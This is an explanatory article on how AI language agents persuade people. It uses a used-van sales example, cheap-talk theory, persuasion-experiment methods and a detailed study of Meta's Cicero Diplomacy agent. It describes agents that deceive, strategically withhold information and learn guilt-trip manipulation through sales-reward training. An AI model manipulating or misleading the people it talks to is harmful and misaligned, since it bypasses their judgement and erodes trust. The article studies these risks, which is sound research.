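# Persuasion by machines: how AI agents use argument and appeals to self-interest to influence human decisions

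## Persuasion, manipulation and appeals to self-interest

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do, usually through conversation. It is carried out by a language agent, a system that pursues a goal by conversing and taking other actions. The agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to write more of it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the term for models that draw on outside resources such as the internet, or that work through a task in a chain of prompts. The pattern has since become fairly standard. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model inside a loop that observes, plans, calls tools, updates a memory and checks results. A chatbot that answers a question about vans is barely an agent, but it becomes one if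 it is told to sell vans and given a stock list, a memory of earlier chats and the ability to book test drives.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to buy things or sign petitions. The persuader is the party that tries to change a belief or decision, and the recipient is the person who holds that belief or makes that decision. The stake is whatever the persuader, or whoever deploys it, gains from the recipient's decision.

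### One sale, four kinds of influence

Suppose a used-van dealer runs a language agent on its website to sell vans, and a florist who needs one writes in.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. For example, an AI agent selling a used van might send a buyer the van's service record and fuel figures, and calculate for her that it would burn a third less diesel than her current one. She can check all of this and still decide not to buy.

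Researchers often use "persuasion" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where the word separates honest pitches from dishonest ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts any influence aimed at belief or behaviour as persuasion, including manipulation, and calls the reason-giving kind "rational persuasion". The term "persuasive effect" also uses the broad meaning and covers anything that influenced the recipient.

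Deception means causing someone to believe something that the speaker thinks is false. The agent deceives the florist if it writes that the van had one previous owner when the records show four. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes clear that deception does not require a false statement. The agent could also deceive the florist by sending photographs of the van's good side so that the florist will think there is no dent. Whether software can intend anything is harder to settle. In the chapter on influence in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), El-Sayed, Brown, Keeling and colleagues doubt that assistants literally intend to deceive. They add that an assistant may still lead people to believe falsehoods where that serves a user's goal.

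Coercion changes the florist's options rather than her beliefs. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines it by the coercing agent's use of threats and imposed costs. For example, the agent might write that her old van will stay in the dealer's workshop until she signs for the new one. She knows what the agent is doing, which is usual with coercion and much less usual with deception.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, typically by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. Suppose a florist tells an AI sales agent that her van once broke down on the morning of a funeral and the wreaths arrived late. Every later message from the agent mentions the bereaved family, until she buys. The agent hasn't lied or threatened her, but it has used a guilt trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes guilt trips in its opening list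 of tactics, though philosophers still dispute what, if anything, these tactics have in common.

Real sales talk mixes persuasion, manipulation and appeals to self-interest. People accept a threat more readily when it comes with a justification, and a single message can contain both an accurate service record and a guilt trip.

### Appeals to self-interest and mutual benefit

An appeal to self-interest is an argument that the recipient should do something because they will gain from it, such as "You will save £900 a year on diesel". "A small family firm needs the sale" is an appeal to kindness instead. Adam Smith made the classic statement of the idea in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought that people who need help from others do better to appeal to their self-love than to their benevolence, and that every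 bargain has the same form: "Give me that which I want, and you shall have this which you want".

Appealing to someone's self-interest is legitimate in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues' example of rational persuasion is an assistant that persuades a user to exercise by describing the benefits for the heart. Like any other reason, an appeal to self-interest can be false or incomplete. An agent recommending a van might claim that it will save the buyer £900 when the real saving is £300, or leave out the cost of insuring it.

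A mutual-benefit proposal presents a deal as better for both sides than no agreement. Suppose the dealer would sell the van for anything above £6,000 and the florist would pay anything up to £8,000. The £2,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the deal, and the price determines how they split it. The florist gets £1,800 of the surplus if she pays £6,200, but only £200 if she pays £7,800. The agent can truthfully write "this deal leaves us both better off" at either price.

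Negotiation researchers distinguish distributive, or win-lose, bargaining over how to divide the total from integrative, or win-win, bargaining that makes the total larger (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*). If a year's servicing costs the dealer £200 and is worth £500 to the florist, including it in the deal raises the surplus from £2,000 to £2,300. An agent that spots this helps the florist and also gains another £300 to bargain over.

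A deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss an old example from the philosophy of exploitation, in which a traveller with plenty of water meets a man dying of thirst in the desert and charges him a huge price. The sale leaves both better off, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage of the buyer's circumstances. Mutual benefit is measured against having no agreement, which is a very low bar when no agreement means death. For the florist, no agreement might mean having no van in the week of Mother's Day, and an agent that had inferred this from her messages could ask £7,950 and truthfully call it a good deal for both.

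### Why anyone believes a seller

The dealer and the florist are in a mixed-motive situation, meaning their interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Both want a sale between £6,000 and £8,000, but one wants a higher price and the other a lower one. The florist knows the agent has a stake, so should she believe anything it writes?

Economists study this under the name "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. When the speaker's and listener's interests coincide completely, the speaker has no reason to mislead. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a bomb disposal squad. When their interests are wholly opposed, whatever the speaker gains by being believed the listener loses, so the listener does best to ignore the talk. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Schelling had noted this contrast by 1960,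 and the cases in between prompted the standard model, which Sobel and Crawford (1982) worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a better-informed speaker with a stake does pass on information, but only the range in which the truth lies.

An invented case shows why. The florist has to decide how many deliveries a week to make with the van, from 0 to 100. The right number depends on the van's condition, which only the dealer knows. To her, every number is equally likely to be right. The dealer wants her to make 10 more deliveries than the right number, because busy vans come in for paid servicing, but no more than that, because the dealer's warranty covers breakdowns. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the number she chooses and the number that side prefers.

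If she believed exact figures, the dealer would add 10 to every one. She would learn to subtract 10, the dealer would then add 20, and the figures would soon be meaningless. Two vague messages are more reliable: "light work" for any condition below 30 and "heavy work" for any condition above it. On "light work" she plans for the middle of the lower range, 15 deliveries, and on "heavy work" for the middle of the upper one, 65. If the van's condition is exactly 30, the dealer would like 40 deliveries, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers the plan of 15 for any worse van and the plan of 65 for any better one. She can therefore believe the message, because sending the true one is always in the dealer's interest.

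The dividing line is 50 minus twice the dealer's bias. With a bias of 10, it is 30. With a bias of 25, it is 0, so the lower range vanishes and she learns nothing from what the dealer says. Even when the bias is small, she may not believe the dealer. As Dean's lecture also explains, there is always an outcome in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker, being ignored, says nothing informative.

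In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot falsify it, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. The claim that a vehicle "runs beautifully" is close to cheap talk, while a stamped service record is near the other end because it can be checked. A florist who knows that such records exist can also draw conclusions from a missing page.

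This reasoning assumes that the recipient knows about the stake and roughly how large it is. If the florist takes the chat window for a neutral adviser on vans, she sees no reason to discount its advice, and the model no longer gives grounds to expect coarse but honest talk. This is one reason most accounts of manipulation give so much weight to hidden aims.

### How researchers measure persuasion

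Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one basic design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with political statements, had them chat with a language model, and asked again. For some participants, the treatment group, the model had instructions to argue for a set position. The persuasive effect is the difference between this group's average rating afterwards and that of a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

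Researchers assign participants to groups at random so that the groups are alike on average. If people chose their own group, those already leaning towards the position might be more likely to choose the persuasive conversation. Researchers can check the assignment by comparing the groups' starting attitudes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 participants were split into three groups, whose starting attitudes averaged 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, a spread that chance alone would often produce.

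The control group usually has a conversation too, on a harmless topic such as travel in *DeliberationBench* (2026). Half of that experiment's policy questions were about how chatbots should deal with people, so chatting with one might itself have shifted opinions. Researchers could not have detected such an effect with a control group that only filled in forms.

In an invented example, a thousand people rate the statement "The city should ban diesel vans from its centre". Five hundred of them then talk with an agent that argues for the ban, and the others talk with the same model about holidays. Both groups start with an average rating of 46. Afterwards the average is 57 in the group that heard the arguments and 49 in the control group.

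| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 46 | 57 |
| Control conversation | 46 | 49 |

The persuasive effect is 57 minus 49, or 8 percentage points. The treatment group rose by 11, but the control group rose by 3 without any argument, perhaps because the first question had set people thinking, so those 3 points are not counted as the agent's effect. The 8 points are an average change, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everybody may have moved by 8 points, or one person in five by 40 while the rest stayed put. Researchers also give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 experiments out of 100. With a thousand people it might run from 5 to 11, and with fifty it would probably include zero.

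The meaning of "percentage points" depends on what is measured. For attitudes it means points on the rating scale, and for petitions the share of people who sign. In the charity experiment of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, so one point is one extra penny per person.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of unit. In the Google DeepMind study, the control group read cards that leaned to one side, so the results show what conversation adds to slanted written material. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared its results with chance. People chose one of five books, so random picking would land on the sponsored one 20 per cent of the time. In one version of the experiment, 90 of 402 people (22 per cent) took the sponsored book, which is too close to chance to count as influence. In another version,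 247 of 404 (61 per cent) took it.

Careful teams preregister their studies, filing their hypotheses and analysis methods before they see any data. Otherwise, a team that measured petition signing, donations and half a dozen attitudes could report only the outcomes that happened to change.

The size of a persuasive effect doesn't show how the agent produced it. An agent could get the same eight-point effect by appealing to guilt or by presenting a fuel calculation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured the methods separately, using a language model to search the transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency.

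A person's attitude can change without their actions changing. The florist may come to agree that the van is a bargain and still not buy it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both attitudes and actions, using real petitions. Participants who said they would sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails, and the researchers counted only those who finished. Across the 15 versions of their first experiment, the conversations that raised support for a petition most were no more likely than the others to produce the most signatures. Most studies collect only attitude ratings, which are easier to gather.

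### An older subject and a current dispute

The study of computers as persuaders is older than language models. In 1996 the psychologist B. J. Fogg coined the word "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", for a field that went on to examine websites and devices designed to change behaviour. Others built programs that bargained with people, including NegoChat, which negotiated job offers in typed English. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reports that NegoChat did better than its predecessor, partly at the expense of the people it negotiated with.

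There are three competing views of how language agents will use the same opportunity to influence people. The first is that they can bargain honestly, looking for deals that suit both sides and proposing only what they plan to carry out, as Meta intended its agent Cicero to do in the board game Diplomacy. The second is that an agent with a stake in the outcome will manipulate people, because a misleading message will sooner or later serve its interests better than a true one. The third is that machine persuasion will have modest effects outside experiments, because people won't be paid to stay in the conversation.

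## The Cicero agent and the case for honest bargaining

Cicero is a language agent that Meta's AI research lab built to play Diplomacy, a board game that depends on private negotiation. It is the best case for the honest-bargaining view because its designers wanted it to persuade other players by working out a plan they had reason to accept and then describing that plan truthfully. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, Science, 2022) describes the agent.

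Cicero is an old system. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion, according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Cicero is still worth studying because a separate planning program chose what to propose, and the team published the rule that program followed. When a single large language model both chooses the proposals and writes the messages, it is much harder to find out why it suggested one deal and not another.

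### A game of promises that nobody can enforce

The board is a map of Europe in 1901, and the players are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Thirty-four of the map's regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each player commands armies and fleets, which can stay where they are, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. When one unit faces another without support, the result is usually a standoff, so players rarely get far without a neighbour's help.

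Before each round of moves, the players talk in private, two at a time. Then everyone writes down their orders, which take effect at the same time. Nothing obliges players to keep their word, so an ally who promised support may attack instead.

Most games end without an outright winner. In the online Diplomacy league that Cicero entered, play stopped after the 1908 moves, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If the seven players finished with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and no centres, for example, the leader would get 42 per cent and the runner-up 27. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so a deal can raise the shares of both players who make it only if the combined share of the other five falls.

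### Tying the words to a plan

Programs that play chess and Go became stronger than any human by playing against themselves. In the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Noam Brown, one of Cicero's makers, explained why this fails when a player needs allies. A bot that learned to negotiate from scratch might do so in a language people can't understand, and the six humans at the table would work with each other instead. Its moves could cause the same problem, because people have conventions about which support an ally should offer, and a bot with different conventions makes a useless ally.

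The team therefore started from human play. The site webDiplomacy.net supplied 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with almost 13 million messages. They took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further to predict each message from the conversation so far, the state of the board, past orders and the sender's rating. During play they set the rating to the highest of five bands so that the model would imitate the better players.

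Such a model only imitates Diplomacy players, who lie to each other. The team therefore conditioned each message on an intent, a set of planned actions for the speaker and the recipient. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Given a different intent in the same position, it writes a different message.

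To train a model this way, the researchers needed an intent for every old message, but the records contained only messages and orders. The orders were a poor guide to intent, because the sender might have been lying or might have changed plans later in the turn. So the team trained a second model to infer the intended orders from a conversation, using only turns that looked truthful. To find these, they had a language model estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement). When labelling a message, they also added an imaginary exchange after it in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders.

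The basic version of this second model recovered the right orders for 77 per cent of 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand. The improvements raised this to 97 per cent, and the last four points came from the restriction to truthful turns.

Under this procedure, if a human player wrote "I'm moving to Burgundy" and then moved somewhere else, the message was still labeled with a move to Burgundy, as if the player had been sincere. The language model therefore learned from liars' messages too, but it learned them as honest ways of announcing a plan. During play, the planning program supplied the plan that Cicero really had at that moment, and the language model put it into words.

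Cicero's messages usually matched its plans, but not always. Two expert players on the team rated messages for 126 game situations, without knowing which version of the model had produced each one. They judged 93 per cent of messages from the full model consistent with the plan, against 83 per cent from a version that was given the state of the board but no intents.

### Predicting what the other player will do

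To propose something useful, Cicero had to predict how the other player would act. Copying human behaviour was not enough for this either, as an example in the supplement shows. A model trained to imitate human moves gave England a 94 per cent chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then sent England a message thanking it for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The model now gave Belgium an 85 per cent chance. In the human games, such thanks nearly always followed a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as proof of one. Any player could have manipulated an agent built this way by thanking it for agreements it had never made.

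Cicero's planner, an algorithm called piKL, corrects for this by assuming that players want two things at once. They want a good result, and they tend to play as people usually play in that position after that conversation. The rule for predicting them is:

chance(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(v(a) / λ)

Here *a* is a possible action, meaning a full set of orders for all of a player's units. *h(a)* is the probability that a model of human play assigns to that action, given the board and the conversation. *v(a)* is the action's value to the player, measured as their expected share of the final score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program calculates the right-hand side for every action and then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

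The parameter λ sets how strongly habit counts against advantage. Each time one action is worth λ more than another, its odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. With a large λ, the prediction stays close to ordinary human play, and with a tiny one, the predicted player takes the best action nearly every time.

The formula gives the probabilities *p(a)* that maximize the player's average value minus a penalty for departing from human habit. The penalty is λ times the average of log(*p*/*h*). At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one action to another can help, so *v* − λ log(*p*/*h*) must be the same for every action. Solving for *p* gives the formula above.

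The value of an action depends on what everybody else does, so Cicero could not make its prediction in a single step. It predicted both players' actions, recalculated the values against those predictions and predicted again, for 256 rounds with each opponent, and averaged the results. In each round it drew one of six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments, so that its forecast allowed for both opponents who follow their habits and opponents who calculate.

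Conversation affects the forecast only through *h*, and a promise changes the forecast more when keeping it benefits the player who made it. If England writes that it will withdraw, withdrawal becomes more likely, but the value term can cancel most of that effect if withdrawing would hurt England.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrated this with three versions of an exchange in which Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce in their fight. When England accepted, the planner predicted with 85 per cent probability that England would retreat, and Cicero pulled its fleet back. When England replied with suspicion, the planner put the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent, and Cicero attacked first. In the third version, England agreed on condition that Cicero also move two armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies on the coast, because moving them would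 have left it too exposed.

### Choosing what to propose

An intent has two halves. Cicero's half is the action it currently plans to play, and Brown and colleagues give a two-step rule for the recipient's half.

The program first discards implausible actions. It keeps an action only if it is at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely action under both the planner's forecast and a model of what people talk about in such conversations. An action can be likely enough because it benefits the recipient, because it fits what the two have been saying, or both. The program then picks the remaining action with the highest expected value for Cicero.

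To illustrate the rule, suppose Cicero is playing Germany and is about to write to France, which has four possible actions. Assume that λ is 0.1 and that both plausibility checks use the same human-like probabilities.

| France's action | Human-like probability | Value to France | Value to Cicero | Weight | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.22 | 32% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 8% |
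| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1% |
| D | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 4.06 | 59% |

The weight for A is 0.30 × exp(0.20 / 0.1), which is 0.30 × 7.39, or 2.22. The four weights add up to 6.87, and dividing 2.22 by that total gives 32 per cent.

The most likely action is D, at 59 per cent, so the cut-off in the forecast is a tenth of that, 5.9 per cent. C falls below the cut-off and is eliminated, although it would be by far the best result for Cicero. It would have passed on human habit alone, since 0.05 is just over a tenth of 0.45, but it fails because France would gain nothing from it. Of the remaining actions, Cicero proposes A, which is worth 0.30 to it, against 0.18 for D and 0.05 for B.

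France would have done slightly better with D, but Cicero chooses the proposal that benefits itself most, within a limit that depends on the recipient's benefit. Here France gives up 0.02 and Cicero gains 0.12. The limit is fairly loose, though. If A were worth only 0.05 to France, A's predicted chance would fall to just under 10 per cent and the cut-off would rise to about 8 per cent. Cicero would still propose A because people do A quite often, even though D would be worth more than four times as much to France.

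The rule checks only that the recipient might plausibly go along with a proposal, not that they would end up better off than with no agreement, which is what a mutual-benefit proposal promises. Proposals that pass the check usually do benefit the recipient, because players seldom go along with what hurts them. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* describes the plans behind Cicero's messages as "often" mutually beneficial, which is about right. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, a member who signed as NB said more bluntly that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score, with a penalty for straying from human-like play.

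None of this makes the proposals dishonest. The van dealer who asks £7,800 when he would take £6,200 is also choosing the deal that suits him best among those the florist might accept, and most people would call that ordinary bargaining. France can see the whole board and can reply that it prefers D. The rule becomes more troubling when the recipient cannot see the alternatives, as when a customer relies on a seller's agent to tell her which models are in stock.

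### Filters, and the limits of candour

The language model wrote several drafts, and a series of filters removed the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, looked for nonsense. In the league games they blocked about 53 per cent of drafts. Simpler rules caught repetition, insults and chat about subjects the agent had no information about, such as time zones.

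Another filter checked Cicero's messages against its plan. It estimated how likely Cicero's planned action would look before and after a message, and dropped the message if it made the action look clearly less likely. If Cicero meant to move to Norway, for example, the filter would drop a draft suggesting it was staying at home. In tests, the filter caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan, but that figure is rough because the test set contained only 20 such messages.

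The value-based filter was meant to catch messages that could harm Cicero's own plans. A model that puts its real plans into words may tell an opponent about an attack and so ruin it. For each of eight drafts, the program predicted how the recipient would act after reading it, then calculated the value of Cicero's planned action against that response. If the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.007 of the total score, or by a factor of 1.1, it discarded the worst three and picked at random from the other five. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would intervene about 15 per cent of the time.

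In another invented case, Cicero is playing Germany and plans to take Denmark from Russia. The draft "I'm going for Denmark this autumn" would lead Russia to defend, and might lower Cicero's expected score from 0.190 to 0.180. The draft "Are you worried about England in the north?" would leave the score at 0.190. The announcement's drop of 0.010 exceeds 0.007, so it is at risk of removal, while the question is likely to be kept. Both drafts are compatible with the plan, but only the announcement would help Russia.

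Together, the two filters should keep Cicero's messages honest about its plan, but they let it withhold information when that helps it. In the supplement, Brown and colleagues write that the filters pick messages that strengthen the partner's belief that Cicero will do as it plans, and that push the partner's behaviour in Cicero's favour. Russia could infer something from Cicero's silence, as the florist does from a missing page in the service record, but only if it knew how the filter worked. The people who played against Cicero did not know, and they had five minutes a turn for conversations with up to six others.

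Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, thought that honesty did little harm to Cicero's play. He told Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the agent did better even when it openly announced its attacks, because players then trusted it when it said it would not attack. He said it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. The team's test of the value filter is consistent with honesty being a small disadvantage. When expert players preferred one message to another, they chose the one the filter had kept 62 per cent of the time, which is better than chance, but they preferred the blocked message in the other 38 per cent.

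### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a fast-paced online league. It sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents.

Cicero took 25.8 per cent, nearly twice an equal share of 14.3 per cent. This is a more telling comparison than the other six players' average of 12.4 per cent, which follows from Cicero's share because the seven shares add up to 100. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of people who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 players with five games or more. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. One person who played 11 games did better than Cicero, averaging 35 per cent.

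The scores do not measure how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its results, since an agent with excellent tactics could do well while writing mediocre messages. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies negotiation agents, raised this doubt in a news report that his institute reprinted, USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). He called the work impressive but noted that experts had judged about a tenth of the messages inconsistent with the plan or the board.

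In the supplement, the researchers counted how often Cicero and another player coordinated an attack, with one supporting a move that the other actually made. This happened 2.6 times a game. If Cicero had submitted the orders it had planned before anyone spoke, the figure would have been about 2.1, which is some evidence that conversation improved coordination. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

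Games between programs were less informative. Against six copies of an agent that only imitated human players, Cicero scored 32 per cent, a version that sent no messages scored 13.7 per cent, and a version that sent messages without using intents or filters scored 35.5 per cent. The number of messages swayed the imitation agents, regardless of content, because friendly chatter and friendly behaviour go together in human games. Sending more messages to copies of Cicero itself made hardly any difference.

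The best-known example of Cicero's persuasion comes from a test game against one of the researchers, who was playing Turkey. Cicero, as France, offered to cooperate but insisted on having Tunis. Turkey refused. Cicero repeated that it needed Tunis and said Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey said those targets were impossible. Cicero then gave the route, from Greece to the Ionian Sea to the Tyrrhenian Sea, and added that Austria would collapse once Rome was gone. Turkey answered "hm, you're right" and "good ideas".

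Bakhtin and colleagues accurately describe this as changing a player's mind by proposing mutually beneficial moves. Turkey wrongly believed that Rome was out of reach. Cicero corrected that belief and appealed to Turkey's self-interest with a sequence of moves that Turkey could check on the board. Cicero's own interest was also clear, since it had just said that it wanted Tunis. The moves hurt Austria, which had no part in the conversation.

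Other published exchanges follow the same pattern. In one, Cicero was playing Germany and had lost Munich to France. It wanted Munich back and Holland left alone. France, under pressure from Italy in the south, asked for Liverpool and freedom to act in London in return. Cicero agreed, which let both turn to easier targets at England's expense. This is one example from many games, chosen by the company that built the agent, so it shows that such deals were possible but gives little evidence of how common they were.

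### Does honesty pay, or did the designers impose it?

Bakhtin and colleagues claim that Cicero reached human-level play while its messages were largely honest and helpful to the people it was talking to, in a game where lying is common. The argument is that a lie may win a centre now, but a league game has up to 16 rounds of negotiation, and a player caught lying will find it harder to get support in every later round. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, said that many players lie, but the best do so very rarely because it destroys the trust they have built.

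If that is right, a sales agent that dealt with the same customers repeatedly would not need to be trained to be honest against its own interest. Goff's account supports this reading, since he told Vice that Cicero learned what the best human players learn, that lying is a poor strategy.

The published design suggests that Cicero's honesty came mainly from how the team labelled the training messages and from giving the language model Cicero's real plan. The planner could not have discovered that honesty is beneficial in the long run, because it considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's actions and had no model of how a broken promise would affect a relationship later. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another member of the team, explaining that they abandoned deception partly because the agent was bad at judging how much a particular lie would hurt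 future cooperation.

Cicero is therefore good evidence that designers can build an honest bargainer that also wins. It is weaker evidence that an agent left to pursue its own score would become honest, because Cicero was not left to do that. The design does make honesty easier in one respect. Training rewarded the language model for predicting what people write, never for persuading them, so it did not push the model toward misleading sentences that close deals. The agent's own interest affected its messages only through the choice of proposal and the value filter, where outsiders can examine it.

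Stating a plan is also different from making a promise. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. MetaAI_Official acknowledged that the agent did not always follow through on what it had discussed, because its plan might change, and Goff said it only ever "lied" by accident. The recipient may not see much difference between a changed plan and a broken promise. Suppose a dealer's agent truthfully tells the florist on Monday that it plans to keep the van for her until Friday, but sells it to someone else on Thursday after getting a better offer.

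The supplement gives enough detail to estimate how much weight Cicero gave to keeping its word. When choosing its final action, the program added a bonus to each action's expected score, equal to 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a human-like player would choose that action given the conversation. If what Cicero had said made one action ten times as likely as another, the favoured action gained about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points of the final score. Cicero would still choose the other action if its expected score was a full percentage point higher. Consistency with the conversation therefore mattered mainly when actions had similar expected scores, which is how Brown and colleagues describe it.

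Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a further objection, which the LessWrong commentary also quotes. The planner may prefer positions where betrayal later becomes profitable, in which case Cicero's overall behavior would be deceptive even if each message was honest. The commentary responds that Cicero never held conversations while training against itself, which leaves less room for this, though such habits could still have entered through the choice of plans. Settling the question requires looking beyond the design and comparing what Cicero wrote with what it then did, which *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later attempted.

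### Players who did not know

The people in the league did not know that one of their opponents was a program. The site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the team did not tell players when they were facing an agent. Brown and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and because they expected players who knew to treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it. When the research ended, the team told everyone, and asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations.

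Noam Brown had feared that somebody would spot Cicero within a few games. Nobody did in 40 games, although one player said in a chat after a game that they suspected it. Brown suggested on the podcast that people who receive an odd message assume the sender is distracted or drunk long before they think of a machine.

He also recalled a message he found a little frightening. A player had told Cicero that its units near the border made him nervous. Cicero replied that it understood completely, that it was moving the other way, and that he had its word. Brown said this was true because Cicero had no plan to attack. Even so, the player could not easily judge the reassurance. "You have my word" suggests that the speaker would feel some reluctance to break a promise, but Cicero was reporting the current output of a planner that would run again after the next message.

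Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI, but they did know it was trying to win, as everyone in Diplomacy is. They could therefore discount its messages as they would any other player's. Gratch thought that agents able to influence people needed guardrails. He wanted people to know that they are dealing with an AI and that it will not lie to them. Cicero's designers worked hard to keep it from lying, but for the sake of the experiment they told the players neither that it was an AI nor that it was designed not to lie.

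## The case that an agent with a stake will manipulate

Cicero's language model learned to predict what people write and was not rewarded for winning arguments. But a company with a sales agent on its website has good reason to train the agent by rewarding it for sales. The view that an agent with a stake will manipulate people starts from this difference in training.

Suppose a van dealer's agent has held 10,000 chats, and a training program makes whatever led up to a sale more likely. In some chats, the agent happened to return to a customer's worst memory. Of those chats, 12% ended in a sale, compared with 10% of the others. The program records only sales, so it strengthens the habit. After enough rounds of training, the agent will bring up the bereaved family whenever a florist mentions a late funeral wreath, although nobody at the dealership wanted guilt trips and perhaps nobody has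 read a transcript.

This argument assumes only that a misleading or high-pressure message sometimes works better than a fair one, and that training is thorough enough to find those cases. The agent need not be malicious, and honesty may usually work better. Defenders of honest bargaining answer that liars lose their allies. That is plausible in a Diplomacy league, where the same players meet repeatedly, but a florist may buy one van in ten years and will probably never meet the dealer's next customer, so the dealer may lose little by misleading her.

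### Incentives that nobody intended

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues studied manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. They found no agreed definition of manipulation, even by humans, so they described four axes on which definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. For example, a program that recommends videos and is rewarded for viewing time may increase its reward by steering people into a long series, because many viewers finish what they start even after they stop enjoying it.

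Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about its surroundings and the reward that training maximises. If a path of arrows runs from a decision to the reward through some feature of a person, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For the dealer's agent, one path runs from its message through the florist's knowledge of fuel costs to the purchase, and another runs through her guilt. Both paths end at the same reward, so the agent has an incentive both to inform her and to make her feel guilty.

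The incentive to manipulate also depends on how far ahead training counts rewards. A recommender rewarded only for the next click can increase its reward by showing a lurid headline. One rewarded for a year of clicks can also do so by changing the viewer's tastes, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

A chatbot can acquire an incentive to influence people even without a sales target. Developers adjust chatbots using human feedback, so training favours the kinds of answers people approve of. People who cannot check the facts may reward answers that sound confident as well as answers that are right. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. Models can also learn manipulation without any reward for influence, by imitating the novels and web pages they are trained on, which contain a lot of it.

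An agent with an incentive to manipulate people may still not do it. Training may be too short for it to discover the tactic, or it may have too little influence over people for manipulation to be worthwhile. Designers can also remove the incentive, for example by rewarding a dealer's agent for accurate answers instead of sales.

### Intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues call a behaviour intended if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This sense of intent is unrelated to Cicero's "intents", which were planned moves in a game. The definition is meant to separate accidents from patterns. An agent that mentions the funeral once, by chance, has not intended anything. But if the dealer blocks all mention of funerals and the agent starts dwelling on the brides who might be let down, it has found another way to evoke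 the same feeling, which looks like planning. There is no agreed test for intent, and the clearest proposals require knowing what a system expects and values, which is hard to determine from a language model's weights.

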